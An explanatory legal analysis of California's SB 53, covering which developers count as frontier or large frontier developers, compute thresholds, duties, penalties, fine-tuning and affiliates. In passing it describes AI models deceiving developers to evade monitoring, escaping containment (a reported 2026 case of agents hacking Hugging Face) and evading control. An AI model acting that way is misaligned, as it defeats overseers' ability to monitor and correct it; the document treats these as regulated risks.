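# Which developers California's SB 53 covers: training initiation, affiliates and the $500 million revenue test

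## What SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and what it adds for large ones

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, regulates companies that develop the most heavily trained AI models. They must publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents to the state and allow their safety staff to raise concerns. The largest must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do.

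SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. In 2024 Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required a full set of safety protocols before training began and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, calls the result "very light-touch". The bill does not specify which tests a developer must run or how dangerous a model can be before its developer must hold it back.

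Legislators showed that restraint because they knew too little to write detailed rules but could not safely wait until they knew more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence: companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The Legislature also wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The act therefore has two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue.

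### The three definitions

The definitions fit inside one another, and a company has to work through them in order.

The central term in SB 53 is *frontier model*, which means a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication.

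A common rule of thumb puts that number in terms of a model's size:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, comes to

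6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.008 × 10^26

which is over the line by less than one per cent. With 41 trillion tokens the total would be 9.84 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside the act. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count as well, so the 41-trillion-token model would cross the line after all if its developer spent another 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning. The formula itself is an engineer's estimate. SB 53 contains no method of counting.

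A *frontier developer* is a person (which in a statute includes a company) that has trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are, broadly, the companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share its owner. The Legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while the bill was in progress.

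Only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer, so revenue alone does not put a company in either category. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that has never trained a frontier model is neither. Even a start-up with almost no sales becomes a frontier developer with its first model above 10^26 operations.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in ordinary speech. It is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that what a frontier developer does in building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

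- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The middle item is narrower than it may seem because, on its plain words, it covers only conduct without human oversight. It includes an attack on a power grid by an unsupervised agent, but not the same attack by a model that a criminal gang directs step by step, however much damage follows.

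The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Property includes intangible property, so a theft of trade secrets could count towards the $1 billion in damage. A fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in the victim's share price, does not count.

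Developers must report *critical safety incidents*. The term covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; and a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is the only one of the four that can occur before any harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting some categories to actual harm among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

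### The duties of each tier

The table sets out what every frontier developer must do and what a large one must do on top.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for catastrophic risk | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
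| Transparency report, due by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed | Give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use | Summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under the framework |
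| Internal use of frontier models | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
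| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk | Make no such statement about how it carries out or complies with its framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees who report dangers or violations; notify them of their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors |
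| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The transparency report requirements differ widely between the two tiers. A smaller frontier developer can meet them with a page of product information, covering the languages the model handles, whether it produces text or images, and what it is for. None of the items required in its report concerns danger. A large developer must also include what it found when it assessed the model for catastrophic risk.

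The developer makes those assessments under its *frontier AI framework*, the heaviest duty in the act. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it handles risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards. The developer chooses the content, so two companies can set different thresholds and both comply. But once a developer has published its framework, failing to follow it violates the act.

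SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A frontier developer that keeps a model inside the company therefore owes no transparency report on it. A large developer must still send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, which are exempt from California's public records law. A smaller developer does not have to file anything unless a critical safety incident occurs.

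Whistleblower protection is the most substantial duty shared by both tiers of developer. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the Legislature removed them.

### Enforcement against smaller developers

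SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The penalty provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, opens with the words "A large frontier developer", and no other provision of the act creates a civil penalty. Summaries of the law tend to describe the fines as if they applied to everyone. For example, Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) says that "companies" can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of the reporting or disclosure rules.

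A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer can also commit the first three violations, but it doesn't face the penalty. If two frontier developers each conceal a critical safety incident for a year, one with revenues of $600 million risks a fine, while one with $400 million does not.

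The act's drafting weighs strongly against extending the penalty to the second company. A court would have trouble treating the word "large" in the penalty section as a slip, because the Legislature switched between "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" with evident care. Within a single subdivision, one ban on false statements covers all frontier developers and the next covers only large ones. The opposite reading has some support, since the act requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and the official summary printed with the bill refers to a civil penalty for noncompliance without mentioning size.

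Enforcement against a smaller developer is mostly left to its own employees. The whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code, separate from the penalty section, and they bind every frontier developer. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that protected reporting contributed to the employer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The court must grant appropriate injunctive relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A successful plaintiff can also recover attorney's fees. Regulatory Oversight describes the relief as limited to injunctions and fees. That is true of the relief the new section itself provides, but the section also preserves every remedy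 available under other California laws, including the general whistleblower statute.

These provisions protect the person who reports a violation but do little about the violation itself. If an employee of a smaller developer tells the Attorney General that the company never published its transparency report, the company may not punish her, but the act gives the Attorney General no penalty to seek for the failure to publish.

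Prosecutors might be able to use other law against smaller developers, which SB 53 does not penalise. SB 53 leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. The obvious one to use is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue over business practices that break another statute. A prosecutor could argue that failing to publish a required transparency report is such a practice. The developer would answer that the Legislature chose whom to penalise under SB 53 and left smaller companies out. SB 53 does not settle the question.

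### Models over one line, companies over the other

Most of the heavier duties apply only when a model meets the compute test and its developer meets the revenue test. A large developer's framework "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". Its risk summaries accompany the release of a frontier model, and its reports to the Office of Emergency Services concern internal use of frontier models. Even a company with revenue far above $500 million has none of these duties for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

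Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its 10^26 threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification from Anthropic that its figure includes reinforcement learning. Some of the models may still exceed the threshold, and a commenter under that post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models do. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, but the heavier duties do not extend to its models below the threshold.

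In 2026, agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the compute threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That may be the whole explanation, but a hack by a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is not automatically reportable. Without deaths, injuries or losses above $1 billion, the only category left is deception of the developer, and the state would have had to find both the deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

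One of the extra duties on large frontier developers, running an anonymous reporting channel, also covers models below the compute threshold. The Labor Code part of the act has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which is nearly identical to the main one but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". The channel must therefore accept a covered employee's warning about any of the company's foundation models, whatever its training compute. The same wording protects covered employees at smaller frontier developers who take such a warning to the Attorney General.

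## Who has trained a model or initiated its training

All the duties in SB 53 fall on frontier developers. The bill defines a frontier developer as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on that model to meet the definition of a frontier model.

The definition fits a laboratory that designs a model, trains it on its own chips and releases it. It is much harder to apply to an unfinished training run or to a model that several companies helped develop.

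### The four parts of the definition

SB 53 does not define *person*. The word certainly includes a company, but it is unclear whether it includes informal collaborations, or public bodies such as a state university or a national laboratory. Wiener's earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined the word with a list that included joint ventures, syndicates and associations, and ended with any other nongovernmental organisation or "group of persons acting in concert". That wording seems to exclude public bodies.

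To be covered by SB 53, a developer must have trained a model or initiated its training. The law does not define *initiated*. The word may mean that a developer is covered once a training run starts, rather than only when it ends. It may also mean that a company that orders a run is covered even if another company carries it out. A court could accept both readings. Under either one, a plan to start training is not enough.

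In the phrase "initiated the training of a frontier model", the words "a frontier model" are the hardest to interpret. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model one tenth of the way through a run does not fit that description. Read strictly, the phrase could never describe a run that has just begun, because the network is still untrained.

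The intention clause solves the problem, because the words "or intends to use" would be pointless if the definition applied only after a company had passed 10^26 operations. By then the company "has used" the compute, and courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The words make sense if a company that starts a run planned to exceed 10^26 is a frontier developer from the start. It has initiated the training of a frontier model, even though the run has not yet passed the threshold. The law firm Steptoe reads the act the same way. Its *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says the act applies to developers that have trained such a model or are "in the process of training" one.

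The bill's history supports the same reading. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that covered anyone who had trained, or initiated the training of, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. That version had no intention clause and hardly needed one, since a model could be a foundation model without having reached any particular number of operations. The Legislature later based the bill on a new term, "frontier model", defined in the past tense, and that later text includes the intention clause. The drafters probably saw that the new term would otherwise exclude unfinished training runs.

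The compute threshold applies to "the person" as well as the model, so the person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. This matters a great deal when a company builds on someone else's model, but makes no difference when one company does all the training.

### One run from plan to release

Suppose a company with revenues above $500 million has never trained a frontier model and plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. At an even pace over 100 days, the run uses 2 × 10^24 operations a day and passes 10^26 just after day 50.

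| Point in the run | Operations so far | Duties that have something to attach to |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | None |
| Launch | Close to zero | Whistleblower protections and the anonymous reporting channel; others only if a model in training counts as a frontier model |
| 10% mark, day 10 | 2 × 10^25 | The same |
| Crossing, just after day 50 | 10^26 | Framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and the ban on false statements, all beyond dispute |
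| Completion, day 100 | 2 × 10^26 | Nothing new |
| Release | 2 × 10^26, plus any fine-tuning | Transparency report |

In ordinary usage, training starts when the algorithm starts adjusting the model's weights. A company that is still planning a model only intends to train it, and one that is buying hardware or cleaning data is preparing to train it, although someone could argue that signing the contract for the chips initiates training.

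At launch the company becomes a frontier developer. Its safety staff gain the act's protection against retaliation immediately, because the Labor Code provisions refer to foundation models of any size. (A sceptic could reply that a network on its first day of training isn't a foundation model yet either. By day 10 that reply is weak.)

The other duties refer to frontier models, and it is uncertain whether the company has one on day 10. Suppose the half-trained model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If the half-trained model is a foundation model but not a frontier model, the act only encourages a report.

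The company would argue that this model is not yet a frontier model, because it has had 2 × 10^25 operations of training and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26. It would also argue that the drafters put the intention clause only in the definition of the developer. The state would answer that the definition of the developer already uses "frontier model" for a model whose training has only begun, and that a term normally keeps one meaning throughout a statute. It could add that catastrophic risk includes risk from the "development" of a frontier model, which happens before the model is finished.

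The company has the stronger argument on incident reports, because SB 53 encourages reports on smaller models, and it would be odd to encourage reports on a model that the drafters thought they had already covered. The arguments about the framework are more evenly balanced. SB 53 sets no date by which a new large frontier developer must publish one, and the duty falls on the developer, even though the document must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". A company that waited until day 50 to publish would have an argument, but it would be taking a risk for a seven-week delay.

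Once the run crosses the threshold, there is no longer any dispute, because the model has been trained with more than 10^26 operations whether or not training continues. The legally important day is therefore day 50, when the run crosses the threshold, not day 100, when it ends. Larger runs cross it at an earlier point in training, so a run of 10^27 operations does so when it is 10% complete. Finishing the run changes nothing by itself, and the transparency report is not due until the company deploys the model.

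A developer that already has a frontier model is a frontier developer whether or not it has started another training run, and its framework should already exist. Only the duties specific to the new model depend on how far its training has progressed.

### Runs that stop early, runs that grow and models in retirement

Suppose the company abandons the run on day 20, at 4 × 10^25 operations. It was a frontier developer for those 20 days, but on the statute's plain words it stops being one, because it has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. The present tense of "intends" weighs against the alternative reading, in which the company's intention at launch makes the status permanent. Permanent status would also mean very little for a company that never produced a frontier model.

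A company's loss of frontier developer status would matter to its employees. Suppose a safety engineer reports a danger on day 15 and the company dismisses her on day 25. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate, but the company may no longer be one by day 25. She could still sue under California's general whistleblower law. She could also argue that, because SB 53 must be construed liberally, the company cannot escape a protection that applied when she reported the danger.

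Operations from an abandoned run also count if the company later resumes training from the saved weights. If it adds 7 × 10^25 operations a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. If it instead discards the weights and uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, it has trained two separate models, and neither is a frontier model.

A model can also become a frontier model after its original training, because the act counts the operations used in later modifications. Suppose a company plans and completes a run of 9 × 10^25 operations. It is not a frontier developer, and it can release the model without a transparency report. Six months later it decides to add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model about a third of the way through the additional training.

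The developer's own status may change sooner. It has already initiated the training, and once it approves the extension, it also intends to use enough compute. The definition doesn't require that intention to have existed when the training began. Read literally, the definition makes the company a frontier developer when it approves the extension, before any further training, whereas a company planning a new run from scratch becomes one only when the run starts. Few drafters would have wanted that difference, and a court might well not treat the first company as a frontier developer until the extension starts.

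A company that retires a frontier model still meets the definition, which covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and doesn't require that the model still be in use. Acheson and Epstein (2025), two lawyers at the firm Nelson Mullins, similarly advise in *California SB 53* that a developer stays subject to the act for a model once it qualifies, even if its later use of compute falls. They cite no provision for this, but the tense of "has trained" supports them.

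How much the company must then do as a frontier developer depends on whether it has kept the model's weights. If it has, it is storing a frontier model, and storage is one of the activities from which catastrophic risk can arise. A theft of the weights that led to a death would be a reportable incident. If it has deleted every copy, a framework would have no model to apply to. The whistleblower protections would still apply, possibly for decades, to staff who assess the risk of its other foundation models.

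The same tense means that models trained before 2026 count. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three were on the market before SB 53 took effect. If Epoch's estimates are right, their developers, xAI and OpenAI, were frontier developers from the act's first day, even if they had not started training another model.

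### How to prove an intention

A developer's intent matters only from the start of a training run until the run passes the compute threshold, because after that the developer has used the compute regardless of what it intended. Before then, the Attorney General, or an employee suing over retaliation, would have to show how much compute the company had planned to use.

Training runs of this size leave a good deal of evidence. Companies reserve chips months ahead, approve budgets and use smaller experiments to predict how much a longer run will improve the model. The run's configuration files are the most direct evidence. If they specify 800 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (8 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^26 operations.

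The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can be equally good evidence of how much training a developer planned. Many developers lower it along a curve that they fix in advance to end at the last step. If that curve ends at 2 × 10^26 operations, it is hard to believe a company that claims on day 10 that it always meant to stop at 9 × 10^25. Some developers hold the rate steady and lower it only once they decide to stop, so their files contain much less evidence of what they originally planned.

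A harder case is a company that plans to train to 9 × 10^25 operations and continue only if the results are good, because its intention is conditional. Criminal courts have sometimes treated a conditional intention as enough. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill only if the driver resisted had the intent that the federal statute required. The analogy with a civil disclosure law is loose, but a company that has already paid for the chips it would need for the rest of the run would struggle to persuade a judge that it did not intend to use them.

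The company holds most of this evidence, and SB 53 gives the state no power of inspection. The intention clause's usefulness therefore depends on staff coming forward or on the company's own announcements. Developers sometimes announce a training run while it is under way. When Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2.5 model, it wrote that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

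### Suppliers, contractors and customers

A cloud provider that only rents out chips is the easiest case. Its machines perform the operations, but the customer chooses the data, the design and the length of the run. In ordinary English, the customer trains the model and uses the computing power.

SB 1047 had a separate section for cloud companies. It would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to record the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the run. The definition required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. SB 53 has no equivalent section, and CSIS lists it among the laws that bind only developers. A cloud provider whose engineers also designed and ran the training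 would be in a different position, because it would also be doing a contractor's work.

A contractor that trains a model for a customer has trained it, even if it acted as the customer's agent. It has also used the compute, regardless of who paid for it, because the definition does not require owning the chips or keeping the weights.

A contractor that hands the weights to a paying customer appears to be deploying the model, since the customer is a third party that will use it. The contractor would then owe a transparency report at delivery, even if the customer never released the model. It could avoid this if the customer took the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, or if a court decided that a customer who commissioned a model is not a third party.

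The customer's status depends on what *initiated* means. If it means only starting the run, a customer that signs a contract and waits for the weights has not initiated training. If it includes causing the run to happen, the customer has clearly initiated it. The customer must also satisfy the compute condition, and it would argue that the contractor used the compute. The reply is that people routinely use things through others, as a company uses concrete when it hires a builder.

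This question matters because the heavier duties depend on revenue. Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in sales pays a start-up with $40 million in sales to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses the model in its own products. If only the start-up is a frontier developer, neither company has the heavier duties, and any large company could avoid them by contracting out its training. Because courts must construe the act liberally, a court would have good reason to find that the retailer initiated the training.

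The compute condition limits that reasoning, which would otherwise extend to every investor who funds an AI company knowing the money will pay for a large training run. The company that receives the investment decides which model to train and uses the chips to train it. A customer that specifies the model and orders the run is much closer to being the user of the compute. SB 53 does not define the boundary between the investor and the customer, and a cloud company that invests in a laboratory, supplies its chips and has a say over its plans could fall on either side.

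Suppose two companies design a model together and each contributes 6 × 10^25 operations to its training. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. If each company has used only what it contributed, neither has used more than 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer.

A court can avoid that result by holding that each partner used the whole pool, since each took part in training the whole model. It can also treat the collaboration as a person in its own right, which is straightforward if the partners formed a company for the purpose. Even if they didn't, a court may find a partnership under California law if the two businesses carry on a venture for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one. SB 1047 made this unnecessary by covering a "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies have a common owner, the rules on affiliates also apply.

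A company that buys a finished model is outside the definition because it has neither trained the model nor initiated its training. A company with $100 billion in revenue could buy the weights of a frontier model and offer it to a hundred million people without owing a framework, a transparency report or incident reports for it. The seller remains a frontier developer, though it may no longer control the model or know what happens to it. A company that hosts an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, is also outside the definition. If a company buys the whole developer, the developer remains a frontier developer inside the buyer's group.

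### Further training of someone else's model

Many companies take an open-weight model and train it further for their own purposes, and two parts of SB 53 support different conclusions about whether the law covers them.

The compute count for a frontier model includes the original training run and later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used". If an open-weight model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a hotel chain used another 10^21 to fine-tune it to answer guests' questions, the chain would have added less than one part in a hundred thousand to the model's training compute.

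On a *cumulative reading*, the hotel chain is a frontier developer because it has trained the modified model, whose total compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The compute condition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original run, so the original compute counts towards the chain's total. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, concludes that the statute seems to include the base model's compute, and warns that Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, for customer service. As a precaution, Acheson and Epstein advise companies to catalogue every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, and to estimate the cumulative compute of each.

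On an *own-compute reading*, the hotel chain is not a frontier developer, because it has used 10^21 operations and someone else used the rest. The strongest argument for this reading is that the definition would otherwise contain a redundant requirement. A frontier model is by definition one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training such a model were enough, however little of the compute was the person's own, then also requiring that *the person* has used that much would add nothing for a finished model.

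As supporters of the cumulative reading can argue, the clause may be there to cover unfinished runs, and "has used" may simply be the natural wording to pair with "intends to use". But the drafters could have written that the model has received, or will receive, enough compute, and they instead described what the person has used or intends to use.

SB 1047 is further evidence for the own-compute reading. Under that bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. SB 53 contains no such floor, probably because its drafters thought the words "the person has used" already excluded people who did only trivial fine-tuning. Under the cumulative reading, even the most trivial fine-tuning would be enough to make someone a developer. That would conflict with the Legislature's aim of writing a lighter law and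 its declared wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The two provisions are compatible if the counting rule determines whether the modified model is a frontier model, and the words about the person determine whether the modifier is a frontier developer. On this reading, someone who adds 10^21 operations to another company's frontier model has a frontier model but no duties. This is the better reading, but Curl identifies a drawback: companies such as Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight by starting from someone else's weights.

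The own-compute reading for modifiers is also consistent with counting the whole pool of compute against each partner in a joint run. Partners train one model together and share in all the compute as it is used, whereas a modifier starts work after someone else has finished training the model.

Cursor shows how large a modification can be. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trained it further on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning. An agency's blog post, Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), puts the base model at 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. It also relays a disclosure from Cursor that the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute of the earlier Composer 2. On those figures the arithmetic is:

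base model: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

total for Composer 2: 4 × (3 × 10^24) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25

Cursor's own share would be about 9 × 10^24 operations. These figures are rough, and the true ones are higher if the token count leaves out part of Moonshot's training. But both the total and Cursor's share are far below 10^26, so that model falls under the threshold on either reading. The larger model Cursor announced would use ten times 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 1.2 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training it from scratch, so there would be no earlier developer's compute to count or exclude.

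The cumulative reading can also be hard to apply, because a company that modifies a model may be unable to calculate the total compute. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the compute used to train Qwen, so neither a company that builds on Qwen nor a regulator can tell whether the total exceeds 10^26. Outsiders may not even know that a model was built on another one. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning its base model, Kimi, and that the connection emerged only after Kimi employees examined Composer 2.

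Curl proposes a compromise: count cumulative compute, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb and cover Google. It would require changing the law, because the text of SB 53 does not distinguish companies by their line of business. The definition is under review, and the California Department of Technology invited comments on all three developer and model definitions until 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

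In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl suggests that the state may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, since developers could otherwise escape the act by releasing only students. Under the act's current wording, the teacher's compute probably does not count, because the student is a new model and not a modification of the teacher. But a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model, and it has whatever duties apply to the teacher's internal use. A company that distils someone else's model does not become a frontier developer on account of the teacher, because it did not train it.

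### The same run under SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

SB 1047 would have applied earlier than SB 53 does. It defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model", and its central duties came before that training began. If the compute cost more than $100 million, as SB 1047 also required, the company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down fully, and a written safety protocol before starting the run. Under SB 53, the same company has no duties until the run starts and, on the narrower view, few more until day 50.

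Duties tied to the start of training work poorly when a developer later extends the run. The company that finished at 9 × 10^25 operations and extended its run six months later would have had no reason to prepare under SB 1047 before its initial training, and by the time it decided to continue, it was too late to do so. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would not have covered the extension either, because it applied only to models already above the compute threshold. SB 53 handles this case better because coverage depends on the developer's current intent and the cumulative compute.

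SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on who counts as a developer. SB 1047 used the word "performs", which fits a contractor that trains a model better than the customer that commissions it. Under SB 53, the state could use the word "initiated" to argue that the customer is covered too, an argument SB 1047's wording would not have supported.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the compute threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, and the example run passes it on day 5. If the company fixed its plans 30 days before launch, its notice would be due at least 16 days before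 launch.

A developer that knows it will exceed the compute threshold usually also intends to. But a developer might plan a run just below the threshold while expecting, from experience, that later reinforcement learning will push the total above it. That developer may know it will exceed the threshold before anyone has decided to do so. In Europe it would have to give notice, whereas in California it could say that it had not yet formed an intention.

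The EU's definition of a provider covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, *or has one developed*, and places it on the market under its own name. It therefore includes a retailer that commissions a model for its own brand, while SB 53 leaves that case unclear. But the EU definition is difficult to apply during training, because a company in the middle of a run has not yet placed the model on the market. The notice rule makes sense only if the definition includes companies that intend to release their models. A laboratory that never intends to release its model is hard to fit into the definition, whereas SB 53 covers it as soon as it starts a large enough run.

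Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier counts as a new provider if its training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. The hotel chain's training falls far below that threshold, while Cursor's, at about three times the base model's compute, is well above it.

The largest practical difference may be that a provider must notify the Commission when it reaches the threshold or knows that it will. SB 53 does not require developers to register or to announce that they have become frontier developers. A small company could become a frontier developer by starting a run above 10^26 operations, finish the run months later, and never have to notify the state unless a critical safety incident occurred.

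## Which companies count as affiliates

A frontier developer with little revenue of its own may belong to a much larger group, and SB 53 adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries.

A developer's affiliates include the parent companies that control it and the subsidiaries it controls. Sister companies, which have the same owner as the developer, are also affiliates, even if they have never dealt with it. For example, if an AI laboratory and a supermarket chain have the same owner, the supermarkets' sales count toward the laboratory's total in the $500 million revenue test.

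The definition also covers control through intermediaries. Suppose a conglomerate owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a laboratory. The conglomerate's economic interest in the laboratory is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it controls both companies because it decides how the holding company votes, and the holding company can outvote the laboratory's other shareholders.

The effect on a developer's tier is easiest to see near the line. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue has trained a frontier model, and the company that controls it has revenue of $470 million. Assuming neither sells anything to the other, the total is

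$40 million + $470 million = $510 million

and the laboratory is a large frontier developer, although neither company passes $500 million alone. The heavier duties fall on the laboratory alone, because affiliation adds revenue and does not turn the parent into a developer. If the other company merely held some shares and did not control the laboratory, the total would be $40 million and the laboratory would have only the lighter duties.

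Affiliates therefore matter only to a developer whose own revenue is $500 million or less. For that developer, the meaning of "control" determines which other companies' revenue is added to its own.

### Borrowed tests of control

SB 53 does not define "control", and no court or agency has ruled on what the term means in the act. An agency rule is unlikely. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis. A court would have to borrow a test from outside the act.

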